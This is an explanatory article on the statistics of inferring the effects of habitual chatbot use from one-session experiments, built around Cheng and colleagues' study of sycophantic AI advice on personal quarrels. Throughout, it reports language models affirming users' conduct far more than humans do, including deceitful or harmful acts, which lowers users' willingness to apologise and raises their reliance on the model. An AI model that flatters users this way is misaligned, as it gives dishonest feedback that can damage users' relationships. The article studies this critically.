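# Inferring long-term effects of AI advice from single-session experiments

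## What a single session measures and what a claim about habitual use asserts

A single-session experiment on AI advice randomly assigns people to versions of one interaction with an AI system and measures them once, usually straight afterwards. Most experiments on how such advice affects people take this form because it is quick and cheap and allows random assignment. Public concern is about habitual use, meaning repeated, self-chosen use over months or years in ordinary life. If one conversation with a flattering chatbot left people less willing to apologise, readers will naturally ask what a year of such conversations does. The experiment can help answer that question, but only with further assumptions, any of which may be wrong.

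Habitual use of AI is now common. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults report using AI every day. But research on AI emotional support has largely stayed within single sessions, according to *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026). In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) say they ran a three-week trial because earlier studies had looked at single conversations, while people confide in AI systems over weeks and months.

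### The statistical terms

Random assignment means that chance decides which version of the interaction each person gets. If a computer randomly assigns 800 people to two chatbots, half to each, the two groups will differ only by chance at the start in age, temper, marital happiness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any difference that appears between them afterwards therefore comes from the chatbots or from chance. A survey of existing users can't rule out earlier differences, because people who consult a chatbot every night may have been lonelier or more quarrelsome before they started.

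An effect is a difference from a comparator, so the choice of comparator can change the conclusion. A flattering chatbot may look harmful compared with one that scolds, and much less harmful compared with one that stays neutral. It may make no difference compared with what the person would otherwise have done, which might be calling a sister who always takes their side.

Researchers put a confidence interval around an estimated difference to show how uncertain it is because they studied a sample and not the whole population. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value, provided that the statistical model is right. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read statistics, found that many still overstate the certainty that a given interval contains the true value.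 When the question is about long-term effects, it does more damage to assume that the interval also covers uncertainty about whether the study measured the right quantity. A single-session experiment on a million people would yield a very narrow interval for the effect of one session, but it would not show how large the effect of habitual use is.

The effect size $d$ expresses a difference in units of ordinary variation between people:

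$$d = \frac{\text{mean of group 1} - \text{mean of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation of the outcome}}$$

A $d$ of 0.5 means that the two averages are half a standard deviation apart. The measure is useful because most outcomes in this field are ratings, and a point on a seven-point agreement scale, unlike an hour of sleep, has no intrinsic meaning. *Problems and alternatives of testing significance using null hypothesis and P-value* uses this contrast to explain when a standardised measure helps. A standardised measure also lets researchers compare results across studies, which Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, regards as its main value to scientists.

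### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, March 2026) applied this kind of experiment to sycophantic AI, meaning AI that affirms the user's views or actions more than is warranted. As evidence that the subject matters, the paper cites surveys in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, and nearly a third of US teenagers had talked to an AI instead of a human for "serious conversations".

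The researchers first gave three sets of text to 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Newer models have since replaced these. For each model, they calculated an action endorsement rate, which is the share of replies taking an explicit side that affirmed what the user had done or proposed to do.

- On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, human respondents had affirmed the asker in 39% of cases. The models did so about 48 percentage points more often.
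- They took 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault, and selected only posts whose writers had lost the vote. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.
- On 6,560 statements describing deceit, law-breaking, self-harm and other harmful acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The article's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans. On the advice questions, the rate was 39% for humans and about 87% for AI, which is more than double, so the 49% is not a relative increase. The rate also excludes replies that took no explicit side. These were the majority, since the median model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The prevalence study establishes that affirmation is common among the models tested, but it does not measure how people behave in response.

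To measure the effect on people, the researchers ran three preregistered experiments, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan for each in advance. Studies 2a and 2b, with 1,605 participants in total, used imagined conflicts. Each participant imagined being a person in one of four dilemmas, which were adapted from forum posts where readers had condemned the writer and GPT-4o had excused them. The participant read one reply that either affirmed the person's conduct or judged it wrong, then wrote a message to the other party. They also rated how far "in the right" they felt and how willing they were to apologise, do something to improve the situation and change their own behaviour. Study 2a also varied whether the reply's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In study 2b, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had,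 although an AI had written all of them.

Study 3 was more realistic. Each of its 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their past and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The researchers screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits at the start because they had no closely similar conflict to discuss. Those who remained took about 20 minutes to complete the whole survey.

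The table gives the differences between the affirming and the disapproving condition in points on the rating scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Study 2a (imagined, N = 804) | Study 2b (imagined, N = 801) | Study 3 (own conflict, N = 800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
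| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Intention to return for similar questions | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

All of these differences are clearly distinguishable from zero. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author changed how much it affected people's judgement of the conflict, though participants in study 2b who saw the adviser as more objective shifted their judgement more. The shifts in judgement are considerably smaller when the conflict is the participant's own. Willingness to repair was 28% lower in study 2a and 10% lower in study 3. People may hold firmer views about quarrels they lived through, or a live chat may work differently from a fixed text, but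 the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

The published intervals allow a rough conversion into $d$. Study 3 had about 400 people in each group, so an interval 0.53 points wide implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The difference of 0.49 points in willingness to repair is therefore a $d$ of about 0.26. The same calculation gives about 0.63 for feeling in the right.

Cheng and colleagues report one result that goes beyond ratings. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one. Writing an apology is closer to apologising than giving a rating is. But the procedure called for these letters in the imagined dilemmas, where the recipient was fictional and the writer risked nothing.

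The researchers state three limitations. The Reddit verdicts used as a baseline may reflect the norms of one community, although a check against paid online raters gave similar results. The participants were English speakers in the United States. The experiments compared validation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The researchers do not list measuring straight after a single conversation as a limitation. They do say in the discussion that repeated use might compound the risks.

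The lack of a neutral condition affects the interpretation of every row of the table. The experiments found that people were less willing to make repairs when the AI had backed them than when it had told them they were wrong. The article describes sycophantic AI as having "reduced" this willingness, but flattery may have lowered it in the first group, criticism may have raised it in the second, or both. In a separate single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophantic AI, compared with neutral AI, neither increased the blame people placed on the other party nor reduced their perspective-taking. That experiment measured different outcomes, so its results do not contradict the article's, but the contrast is a reason to suspect that criticism produced a good part of the gap.

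A related dispute about baselines followed in the letters pages of *Science* in July 2026, and *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) reproduces parts of it. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that online comments and expert answers may poorly represent real social life, in which humans flatter each other too. Cheng and colleagues replied that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same system as adviser, editor and outside opinion. They called it an open question whether friends and relatives would differ from AI more or less than strangers do.

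### Two quantities

Statisticians define causal effects using potential outcomes, the outcomes that the same person would have under different scenarios. *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2023) defines the average causal effect as a contrast between the average outcomes that a target population would have with and without the treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, since someone who chats with the affirming model in a session can't also have chatted with the disapproving one instead. Random assignment still allows researchers to estimate the average effect, because each group's average outcome estimates what the other group's would have been with the other model.

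Study 3 therefore estimates

$$\tau_{\text{session}} = E\big[\,Y(\text{one affirming chat}) - Y(\text{one disapproving chat})\,\big],$$

where $Y$ is a rating given minutes after the chat and $E$ denotes the average over people like the participants. A claim about habitual use concerns

$$\tau_{\text{habit}} = E\big[\,B(\text{months of self-chosen use}) - B(\text{no use}) \;\big|\; \text{people who choose to use it}\,\big],$$

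where $B$ is how a person behaves, or how their relationships fare, at the end of those months. In words, it is the difference between a person's life with months of self-chosen use and the same person's life without it.

The effect measured in a single session and the effect asserted by a claim about habitual use are separate quantities, and the second is not just a less precise version of the first. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) states the general rule that changing the outcome, the time point, the population, the scale or the comparison defines a different target. Medical regulators have made specifying the target routine. International guidance on clinical trials, summarised in *Estimands in Real-World Evidence Studies* (2023), asks researchers to specify the population, treatment, endpoint, summary measure and "intercurrent events",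 which are roughly events after treatment starts that complicate how it is interpreted, such as a patient giving up the drug. Specifying study 3 and the habitual-use claim in the same way shows how little they share.

| | Study 3 | Claim about habitual use |
|---|---|---|
| Population | US-based English speakers with a suitable past conflict | People who choose to ask AI for advice |
| Exposure | One eight-turn chat with an affirming model | Months of use, on topics and at times of the user's choosing |
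| Comparator | One eight-turn chat with a disapproving model | The same person's life without the tool |
| Outcome | Ratings of rightness and willingness to repair | Conduct in real quarrels; the state of real relationships |
| Time of measurement | Minutes later | Months or years later |
| Events in between | Almost none | Talks with friends, breaks in use, new versions of the model |

The comparison in the right-hand column is one of several possible choices. A parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot at all wants to compare use with no use, while a developer deciding whether to tone down flattery wants to compare months with an affirming system to months with a more critical one.

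Both the researchers and commentators on the *Science* article moved between single-session results and claims about habitual use. The article's title describes sycophantic AI as promoting "dependence", but the experiments measured a rating of how likely participants were to come back. In Stanford's news report, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), Myra Cheng worries that people "will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations", a concern about the future. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, goes further and describes sycophancy as "making them more self-centered, more morally dogmatic", which is a claim that users are changing. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, a United Nations University blog post, describes the harm as already happening to "ordinary people in ordinary conversations".

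Specialists also cite single-session results as evidence of long-term effects. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for a shift from short-term evaluation to the study of longitudinal effects, which it defines as impacts that grow, or only appear, as the interaction continues. Yet it lists reduced prosocial intent among the emotional risks that surface "after prolonged usage", citing Cheng and colleagues, who observed it after one conversation.

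None of these extrapolations is absurd, and some may be right. But they need a supporting argument, and that argument has identifiable parts.

### Five assumptions that join them

To get from the single-session result to the claim about habitual use, one has to assume the following.

1. The size matters. The measured difference must be large enough to change something outside the questionnaire, and it must remain so against a realistic comparator. If most of the gap in study 3 came from the chatbot that disapproved, a person who swaps a sympathetic friend for a sympathetic chatbot may lose very little.

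2. The outcome stands for behaviour. A rating of willingness to apologise is a surrogate outcome, something easy to measure now that takes the place of what one cares about later. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating such measures as interchangeable: repeated endorsement is a fact about the system, increased advice seeking is a change in use, and reduced satisfaction with human relationships is a reported outcome.

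3. The effect lasts. The shift has to survive until the moment at which the person acts. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that sharing feelings with an AI made people likelier to choose an AI the next time, and then concedes that a choice made immediately afterwards may reflect recency more than a durable preference. In the neighbouring field of emotional support, one meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials, cited in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, found significant short-term effects on depression and anxiety symptoms and no significant long-term ones, though most of the trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks.

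4. Repetition does not cancel it. Effects can add up over repeated exposures (accumulation), but the response to each further exposure can also weaken (habituation). A user may come to hear the hundredth "your feelings are completely valid" as a verbal tic.

5. It holds for those who choose the tool. Researchers assign participants to a chatbot, whereas users in ordinary life pick one, and those who pick it differ beforehand from those who do not. They may be more easily swayed by it, or less. They may also use it for other things than quarrels.

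The assumptions interact. An effect that fades within an hour could still do harm, even though it seems to fail the third assumption, if people always consult the chatbot in the hour before they decide whether to send the apology. The effect only has to last from the advice to the action, which may be a short time. Habitual use could then keep renewing a brief effect without any change accumulating in the person.

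If these assumptions fail, habitual use could have a larger effect than a single session shows. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* noted that the experiments covered only brief interactions. It quoted Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who has found that sycophancy tends to worsen the longer a user interacts with a model and who thinks of the problem as "compounded over time". Cheng and colleagues kept the risk to participants low by design, and they point out that commercial models also affirm far more harmful conduct than anything they let participants discuss. A single session could also overstate the effect of habitual use, or even get its direction wrong, if people who rely on a chatbot for comfort become calmer and easier to live with.

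### The same gap in research on older media

Researchers faced this problem with film, television, video games and social media before chatbots. In a laboratory, they can show someone a film clip or an episode, or have them play a game for half an hour, and take a measurement before the person goes home. But parents and legislators wanted to know about the effects of growing up with the medium. Researchers cannot control how children grow up, and assigning years of exposure to something they suspect is harmful would be unethical even if families complied. By the time the question became urgent, almost everyone had the medium at home, so people without it were few and unusual.

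Surveys could follow viewers and players for years, but heavy viewers had chosen to watch more and often differed from light viewers at the outset. The evidence therefore came from short experiments with random assignment and long surveys without it. Much of the dispute over violent media was about whether these two kinds of evidence could support each other. Because each design is strong where the other is weak, it is easy to combine the causal certainty of the experiments with the time span of the surveys and treat a long-term causal effect as if someone had observed it.

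Mitchell and colleagues compare chatbots with older technologies such as recommender systems, which foster compulsive use when they optimise for immediate engagement, and satellite navigation, which can erode people's ability to find their way. They expect larger risks from chatbots, because these personalise their answers, remember the user and invite people to treat them as human.

Those same properties make it harder to infer the effects of habitual use from a single session. A film is the same at every showing, so a researcher who knows what someone watched knows roughly what the exposure was. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, and its two-hundredth conversation with someone may depend on the 199 before it. In study 3, the researchers fixed the model's stance for all eight turns. At home, a user can ask to hear the other side or rephrase the question until the model agrees.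 Two people with the same subscription and the same hours of use may therefore get quite different advice.

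## Judging the size of the measured effect

Cheng and colleagues report the results of study 3, the live chats about real quarrels, both in rating points and as percentages. People who talked to the affirming chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to the disapproving one. These percentages depend on how the researchers happened to number the answers.

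Each percentage is the difference between the groups divided by the average of the disapproving group. Based on the preprint's regression tables, this average was about 4.7 for willingness to repair and 4.1 for feeling in the right, on scales from 1 to 7. Dividing 0.49 by 4.7 gives the 10%, and dividing 1.03 by 4.1 gives the 25%. Numbering the seven answers from 0 to 6 instead would lower both averages by a point, and the same responses would then give 13% and 33%.

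The effect size $d$ does not have this problem, because renumbering the answers shifts both averages by the same amount and does not change the spread between people.

### From a confidence interval to d

Many articles give a difference and its confidence interval but no standard deviation. A reader can usually recover it. If two groups of $n$ people each have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $s\sqrt{2/n}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. An interval of total width $W$ therefore implies

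$$s \approx \frac{W}{3.92}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{difference}}{s}.$$

With about 400 people in each group of study 3, the formulas give a $d$ of about 0.26 for willingness to repair and 0.63 for feeling in the right. Dividing the ends of each interval by the same $s$ gives a range of roughly 0.12 to 0.39 for willingness to repair and 0.50 to 0.78 for feeling in the right.

A $d$ is easier to interpret when converted into the probability that a random person from the affirming group lies further in the direction of the effect than a random person from the other group. If ratings follow bell curves of equal spread, this probability is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no effect, it is 50%.

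| Outcome in study 3 | Difference (points) | Change as a percentage | Implied SD | $d$ (size only) | Chance for a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 | +25% | 1.62 | 0.63 | 67% |
| Willingness to repair | −0.49 | −10% | 1.91 | 0.26 | 57% |
| Intention to return | +0.61 | +13% | 1.98 | 0.31 | 59% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% | 1.41 | 0.33 | 59% |

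If people from the two groups were paired at random, the person who had talked to the affirming chatbot would be less willing to make repairs in 57 of 100 pairs, and the person who had talked to the disapproving one would be less willing in the other 43. The two groups therefore overlapped heavily. The percentages are also a misleading way to rank the outcomes. Relative to how much people ordinarily differ, intention to return and rated quality changed about equally, even though the first changed by 13% and the second by 9%.

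These conversions are approximate, because the published figures are rounded and ratings that stop at 1 and 7 can't follow a bell curve exactly. When a study reports only an adjusted estimate, the interval reflects the variation left over after adjustment, so the implied standard deviation is too small and $d$ is too large. Study 3 avoids this problem because its main regression contained only the condition, which makes its estimates plain differences between the groups. The estimates barely moved, to −0.53 and 1.08, when Cheng and colleagues added the type of quarrel, personality, demographics and attitudes to AI.

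Readers can also easily use the wrong $n$. Study 2a had 804 participants, but its regression included an interaction with the tone of the reply. The published figure of −1.34 for willingness to repair therefore describes only people who read machine-like replies, about 200 in each group. With $n = 200$, $d$ is about 0.85, whereas assuming 400 would give 0.60. With the correct $d$, the effect on willingness to repair was less than a third as large in real quarrels as in imagined ones.

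Even a published $d$ needs checking, since researchers divide by different standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues used the standard deviation of ratings within the groups when each person gave one rating, and the standard deviation of per-person averages when people gave ratings repeatedly over several weeks. Averaging removes some of the day-to-day noise, so the averages vary less than single ratings, and the same difference in points yields a larger $d$. An effect can therefore look larger over several weeks than in a single session even if it didn't grow.

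### How the comparator sets the size

Cheng and colleagues instructed the disapproving chatbot in study 3 to regard whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while keeping a polite tone. They chose quarrels in which reasonable people could side with either person, such as one over leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party. A chatbot that tells every user in such a quarrel that they were wrong will often be as unfair as one that tells every user they were right.

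Let $A$, $N$ and $D$ stand for the average willingness to repair after an affirming, a neutral and a disapproving chat. The measured gap is then a sum of two parts:

$$D - A = (D - N) + (N - A) = 0.49.$$

The gap is the sum of $N - A$, the loss due to flattery, and $D - N$, the gain due to criticism. If a neutral chat would have left people halfway between $A$ and $D$, the loss is about 0.25 points, or a $d$ of 0.13. The researchers left out a neutral condition on the grounds that people react to neutral replies much as they do to approving ones. If that is right, $N$ is near $A$, so the loss could be close to zero and most of the gap comes from the criticism.

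Disapproval can be defended as the benchmark for the imagined dilemmas, because forum readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong and a good adviser would arguably have said so rather than stayed neutral. That defence is weaker for study 3, where nobody had judged the participants' quarrels. The affirming condition was also the realistic one in that study. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, those models endorsed the user at rates much closer to the affirming chatbot's than to the disapproving one's. The experiment therefore compares something like the chatbots sold in 2025 with a disapproving chatbot that no company offered.

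Ibrahim and colleagues, a team that included Cheng and her co-author Cinoo Lee, changed the comparator to a neutral chatbot for this reason. They argued that affirmation and challenge may each have effects, and that only a neutral condition isolates the effect of affirmation. The researchers had the model draft a reply without instructions on what stance to take. Because language models lean towards agreement, they then used a second call to a language model to remove any validation from the draft.

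Against this comparator, the effects of one conversation varied widely with the outcome. Among 391 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI rated it higher on esteem support ($d$ = 0.73) and emotional support ($d$ = 0.54). The effects on expectations about talking with a friend, partner or relative were smaller. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood ($d$ = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough ($d$ = 0.26).

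The 1,099-person experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found neither more blame nor less perspective-taking, is the closest available check on study 3. It suggests that flattery alone changes people's view of a quarrel less than the gap between flattery and condemnation implies. But it measured how participants saw the other person, while study 3 measured how they judged themselves and what they intended to do. Someone can feel entirely in the right about a guest list without thinking worse of the sibling who objected to it. An experiment with affirming, neutral and disapproving conditions and the rating scales of study 3 would separate the effect of changing the comparison condition from the effect of changing the outcome measured.

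A null result is also evidence about how large the effect could be. If the 1,099 people were split evenly between two groups, a 95% interval for $d$ would extend about 0.12 on either side of the estimate. An estimate near zero would then rule out a $d$ of 0.26 on those outcomes, but not a $d$ of 0.1.

According to *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?*, by Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues, researchers on both sides of the debate over whether violent video games affect aggression relied on arguments that conventional significance tests can't support. Proponents of an effect assumed that the violent and non-violent games they compared differed in no important way except violence. Critics treated non-significant results as evidence that there was no effect.

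### How the estimates for violent games shrank

The fullest case for an effect of violent games was a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, by Craig Anderson, Brad Bushman and colleagues. It reported effects on aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour, with correlations ($r$) of around 0.2. For experiments on short-term aggressive behaviour, the correlation was 0.21. With two equal groups, $d = 2r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so this corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.43, larger than the effect on willingness to repair in study 3. Reason (2016) reported that a task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 170 studies and concluded in 2015 that the research showed a "consistent relation" between violent games and aggression, though an effect of almost any size can be consistent.

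Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn had already argued that publication bias inflated the estimates. Publication bias arises when studies with significant results are more likely to be published than studies without them. How much it inflates an average depends on the size of the studies. Suppose the true effect is $r$ = 0.08 ($d$ = 0.16) and many teams each test it on 140 people, with 70 in each group. A study reaches significance in the usual two-sided test only if it happens to find a $d$ of at least 0.33, twice the true value. If journals published only those studies, their average $d$ would be about 0.42. A meta-analyst who pooled them would report an $r$ of about 0.2 and find the studies in good agreement.

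That case is extreme, but the published experiments showed signs of something similar. In a 2017 article, Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder re-analysed the 2010 dataset. Among the experiments on aggressive behaviour, they found that those with larger samples tended to show smaller effects, and that an unusual number of results were only just significant. The original team had reported that the better experiments found larger effects. Hilgard and his co-authors noticed that almost all the results classed as best practice were significant, so stronger selection for significant results could also explain this pattern.

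The corrections they tried gave very different answers.

| Short-term effect on aggressive behaviour in experiments | $r$ | Equivalent $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled published results | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Trim-and-fill, which adds presumed missing studies | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Highest estimate the re-analysis considered plausible | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| P-curve, which uses only the pattern of significant p-values | 0.08 | 0.16 |
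| Lowest estimate the re-analysis considered plausible | 0.02 | 0.04 |

*The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*, a conference summary of the work, concludes that bias had badly inflated the estimates for aggressive feelings and behaviour. It also questions the effectiveness of trim-and-fill, the only correction in the original analysis. The choice of estimate affects how many participants a new study needs. An experiment needs about 140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an $r$ of 0.21 with a one-sided test, and about 960 to have the same chance of detecting an $r$ of 0.08. Four in five of the best-practice experiments had fewer than 140 participants.

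Anderson and Bushman replied, with Sven Kepes, in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. They accepted that selective publication had damaged knowledge of the subject. But after removing outliers and applying several corrections of their own, they maintained that the true effects were only modestly smaller than the published ones. Hilgard's team criticized the short experiments but did not dispute that people who play violent games more tend to be more aggressive. By 2017, both sides accepted that some publication bias existed and that surveys showed a correlation. They still disagreed about whether the laboratory effect was moderate or close to zero, and the answer depended largely on which statistical correction one trusted.

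Bushman, Anderson and colleagues argue in *Reply to Comments on SPSSI Research Summary on Media Violence* that conclusions drawn from the full range of findings are less biased than those drawn from individual studies. This is good advice if the range is complete. When non-significant studies go unpublished, adding more published ones makes the pooled estimate more precise but no more accurate.

The comparison games were also a problem. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, note that violent games may also be more competitive or more frustrating than the comparison games, so an effect of competition or frustration may be mistaken for an effect of violence. They examined violence and difficulty separately and found that neither affected aggressive behaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds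 No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression* quotes their conclusion that researchers may need to reconsider whether such games are useful for studying the causes of aggression.

Selective publication is less of a problem for experiments on sycophantic AI. With 400 people in each group, a difference reaches significance at a $d$ of about 0.14, so filtering out non-significant results would inflate an average much less than it did with groups of 70. Preregistration also makes it harder to leave a disappointing study unreported. The experiment with 1,099 people found no effect and was reported, though in a footnote and a supplement. But study 3 is a single experiment, and readers tend to remember the largest of its several effects. A summary that mentions only how much people felt they were in the right gives a $d$ of 0.63 and omits the 0.26 for what they intended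 to do about the quarrel.

### Small effects on hundreds of millions of people

Suppose flattery has only a small effect against a realistic comparator, with a $d$ of 0.1 or less. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects on individuals can add up to serious consequences across user bases of hundreds of millions. Public-health researchers reason the same way about salt, because a slight fall in everyone's blood pressure prevents many strokes, even though hardly anyone notices the change. Whether small effects add up over time within one person is a separate question.

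A small shift can change many outcomes in a large population. Suppose that willingness to apologise follows a bell curve and that people apologise only if it exceeds some threshold. If half of them would apologise after a disapproving chat, a drop of 0.26 standard deviations in willingness reduces that to 40%. If 2% would break off the friendship altogether, a shift of the same size raises that to 3.6%. Even a $d$ of 0.05 would raise it to 2.25%, which among 100 million users means 250,000 more broken friendships.

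This example depends on the threshold, which nobody has measured. The case for salt reduction rests on long studies that link each increment of blood pressure to a rate of strokes, but no comparable study links half a point on a scale of willingness to repair to a rate of unmended quarrels. If most people who score 4 apologise just as often as people who score 5, the shift may change nothing outside the questionnaire.

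If we drop the threshold and assume that even a small loss of goodwill does proportionate harm, the total is the average loss times the number of users. But this assumption replaces the missing measurement with a value judgement that a hundred million barely perceptible losses add up to something grave.

Multiplying by the number of users also magnifies errors. If the true $d$ were −0.05, because a sympathetic chat calms people down, the same example would give about 230,000 fewer broken friendships. A large user base makes it more important to know the sign of a small effect, but provides no evidence about it. When the interval for an effect includes zero, multiplying by 100 million gives a range from great harm to great benefit.

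The average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. An average fall of 0.49 points could mean that everyone's willingness dropped by half a point, or that one person in five dropped by about two and a half points and the rest didn't change. In the first case the harm may be negligible, but in the second a fifth of users have gone from ready to apologise to unwilling. The experiment can't directly distinguish these possibilities because each participant had only one kind of chat.

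Researchers look for such variation by testing whether the effect differs between kinds of people. Cheng and colleagues found that no trait they measured reliably changed the effect in study 3, and they infer that almost anyone may be susceptible. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects did not concentrate among people with weak social ties or high prior trust in AI, and they similarly write of effects on the median user. Both inferences go further than the tests allow. The standard error for a difference between the effects in two halves of a sample is twice that of the overall effect, or about 0.27 points for willingness to repair in study 3. The effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 0.76 points, more than the average effect itself, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The one hint of variation was that the fall in willingness to repair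 was larger among people who liked AI more, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of traits tested.

Widespread use could also do more harm than multiplying the measured effect by the number of users suggests. Each experiment exposed only one party in a quarrel to an affirming chatbot, but in practice both might consult one. Suppose a quarrel ends when either person apologises, and each does so independently with a probability of 50%. Then 25% of quarrels get no apology. If flattery lowers the probability to 40% for one party, the figure rises to 30%, and if it does so for both, to 36%. This is a reason to worry about widespread use, but only if flattery does make people less likely to apologise.

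### Setting the smallest effect of interest in advance

Before collecting data, researchers can commit to the harm threshold that the argument from scale lacks. A smallest effect of interest is the smallest difference that would matter for a stated purpose, such as changing a product or warning its users. It differs from the smallest effect that a study can detect. Cheng and colleagues write that they aimed for 800 participants in study 3 to detect a $d$ of at least 0.1, but they do not argue that harm begins at 0.1. A sample of 800 would also normally be too small to detect that effect reliably. An 80% chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.1 in a two-sided test requires about 1,570 people in each group. With 400 per group, the chance is about 29%. The shortfall did not hurt the main results, because the effects were larger, but it limits what researchers could conclude from a null result in a study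 of that size.

Conventional labels for effect size also don't show how much an effect matters. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough values for small, medium and large effects, and researchers still use them. But a small effect on suicide would matter more than a large effect on how polite a chatbot seems.

A better way to choose the figure is to tie the rating to something people can recognise. Researchers could ask participants' friends and partners how willing the participant seemed to make amends after a quarrel, then find the smallest difference in self-ratings that the other party notices. They could also start from a rate, for example by deciding that five fewer apologies per hundred quarrels would justify redesigning a product, and use a pilot study to estimate the corresponding shift in ratings. Either way, they should state the figure in scale points,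 say which comparator it refers to, and register it before the experiment.

If the whole interval lies beyond the smallest effect of interest, the effect is large enough to matter. If the whole interval falls short of it, the effect is too small to matter, even if it is statistically significant. If the interval includes it, the result is inconclusive. Showing that an effect is negligible requires large samples. With a true effect of zero and the usual error rates, ruling out a $d$ of 0.2 in either direction requires about 430 people per group, and ruling out 0.1 requires about 1,700.

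In study 3, the loss of willingness to repair was between 0.22 and 0.75 points. If the smallest loss that matters is 0.2 points, the experiment showed an effect that matters, at least compared with a disapproving chatbot. If it is half a point, the experiment didn't settle whether the effect is large enough to matter.

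## Checking whether the measured outcome stands for real behaviour

Even if a chatbot's flattery makes people noticeably less willing to repair a relationship, it may not change what they do. The willingness rating is a useful surrogate outcome if the chatbot's effect on it predicts its effect on apologies. It isn't enough that people who give high ratings also tend to apologise.

### When a correlated measure misleads

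A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still worsen the outcome that the measure predicts. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and many prescribed encainide and flecainide because these drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo, enrolling only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed in a preliminary test. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs probably also caused fatal heart rhythms, which doctors could not have discovered by counting extra beats.

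In 1989, the year the investigators stopped giving patients the two drugs, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion. A measure counts as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. This essentially requires the surrogate to carry everything that the treatment reveals about the outcome. If $A$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the true outcome, then

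$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S).$$

In study 3 of Cheng and colleagues, two people might both rate their willingness to repair at 5, one after the affirming chat and one after the disapproving chat. If the criterion holds, they are equally likely to make amends later. The criterion fails if the first person rereads the chatbot's supportive replies that evening and decides not to apologise. Researchers can check this only in a study that measures both the rating and the later conduct, and even then Prentice's conditions are not straightforward to verify (Molenberghs and colleagues, 2002).

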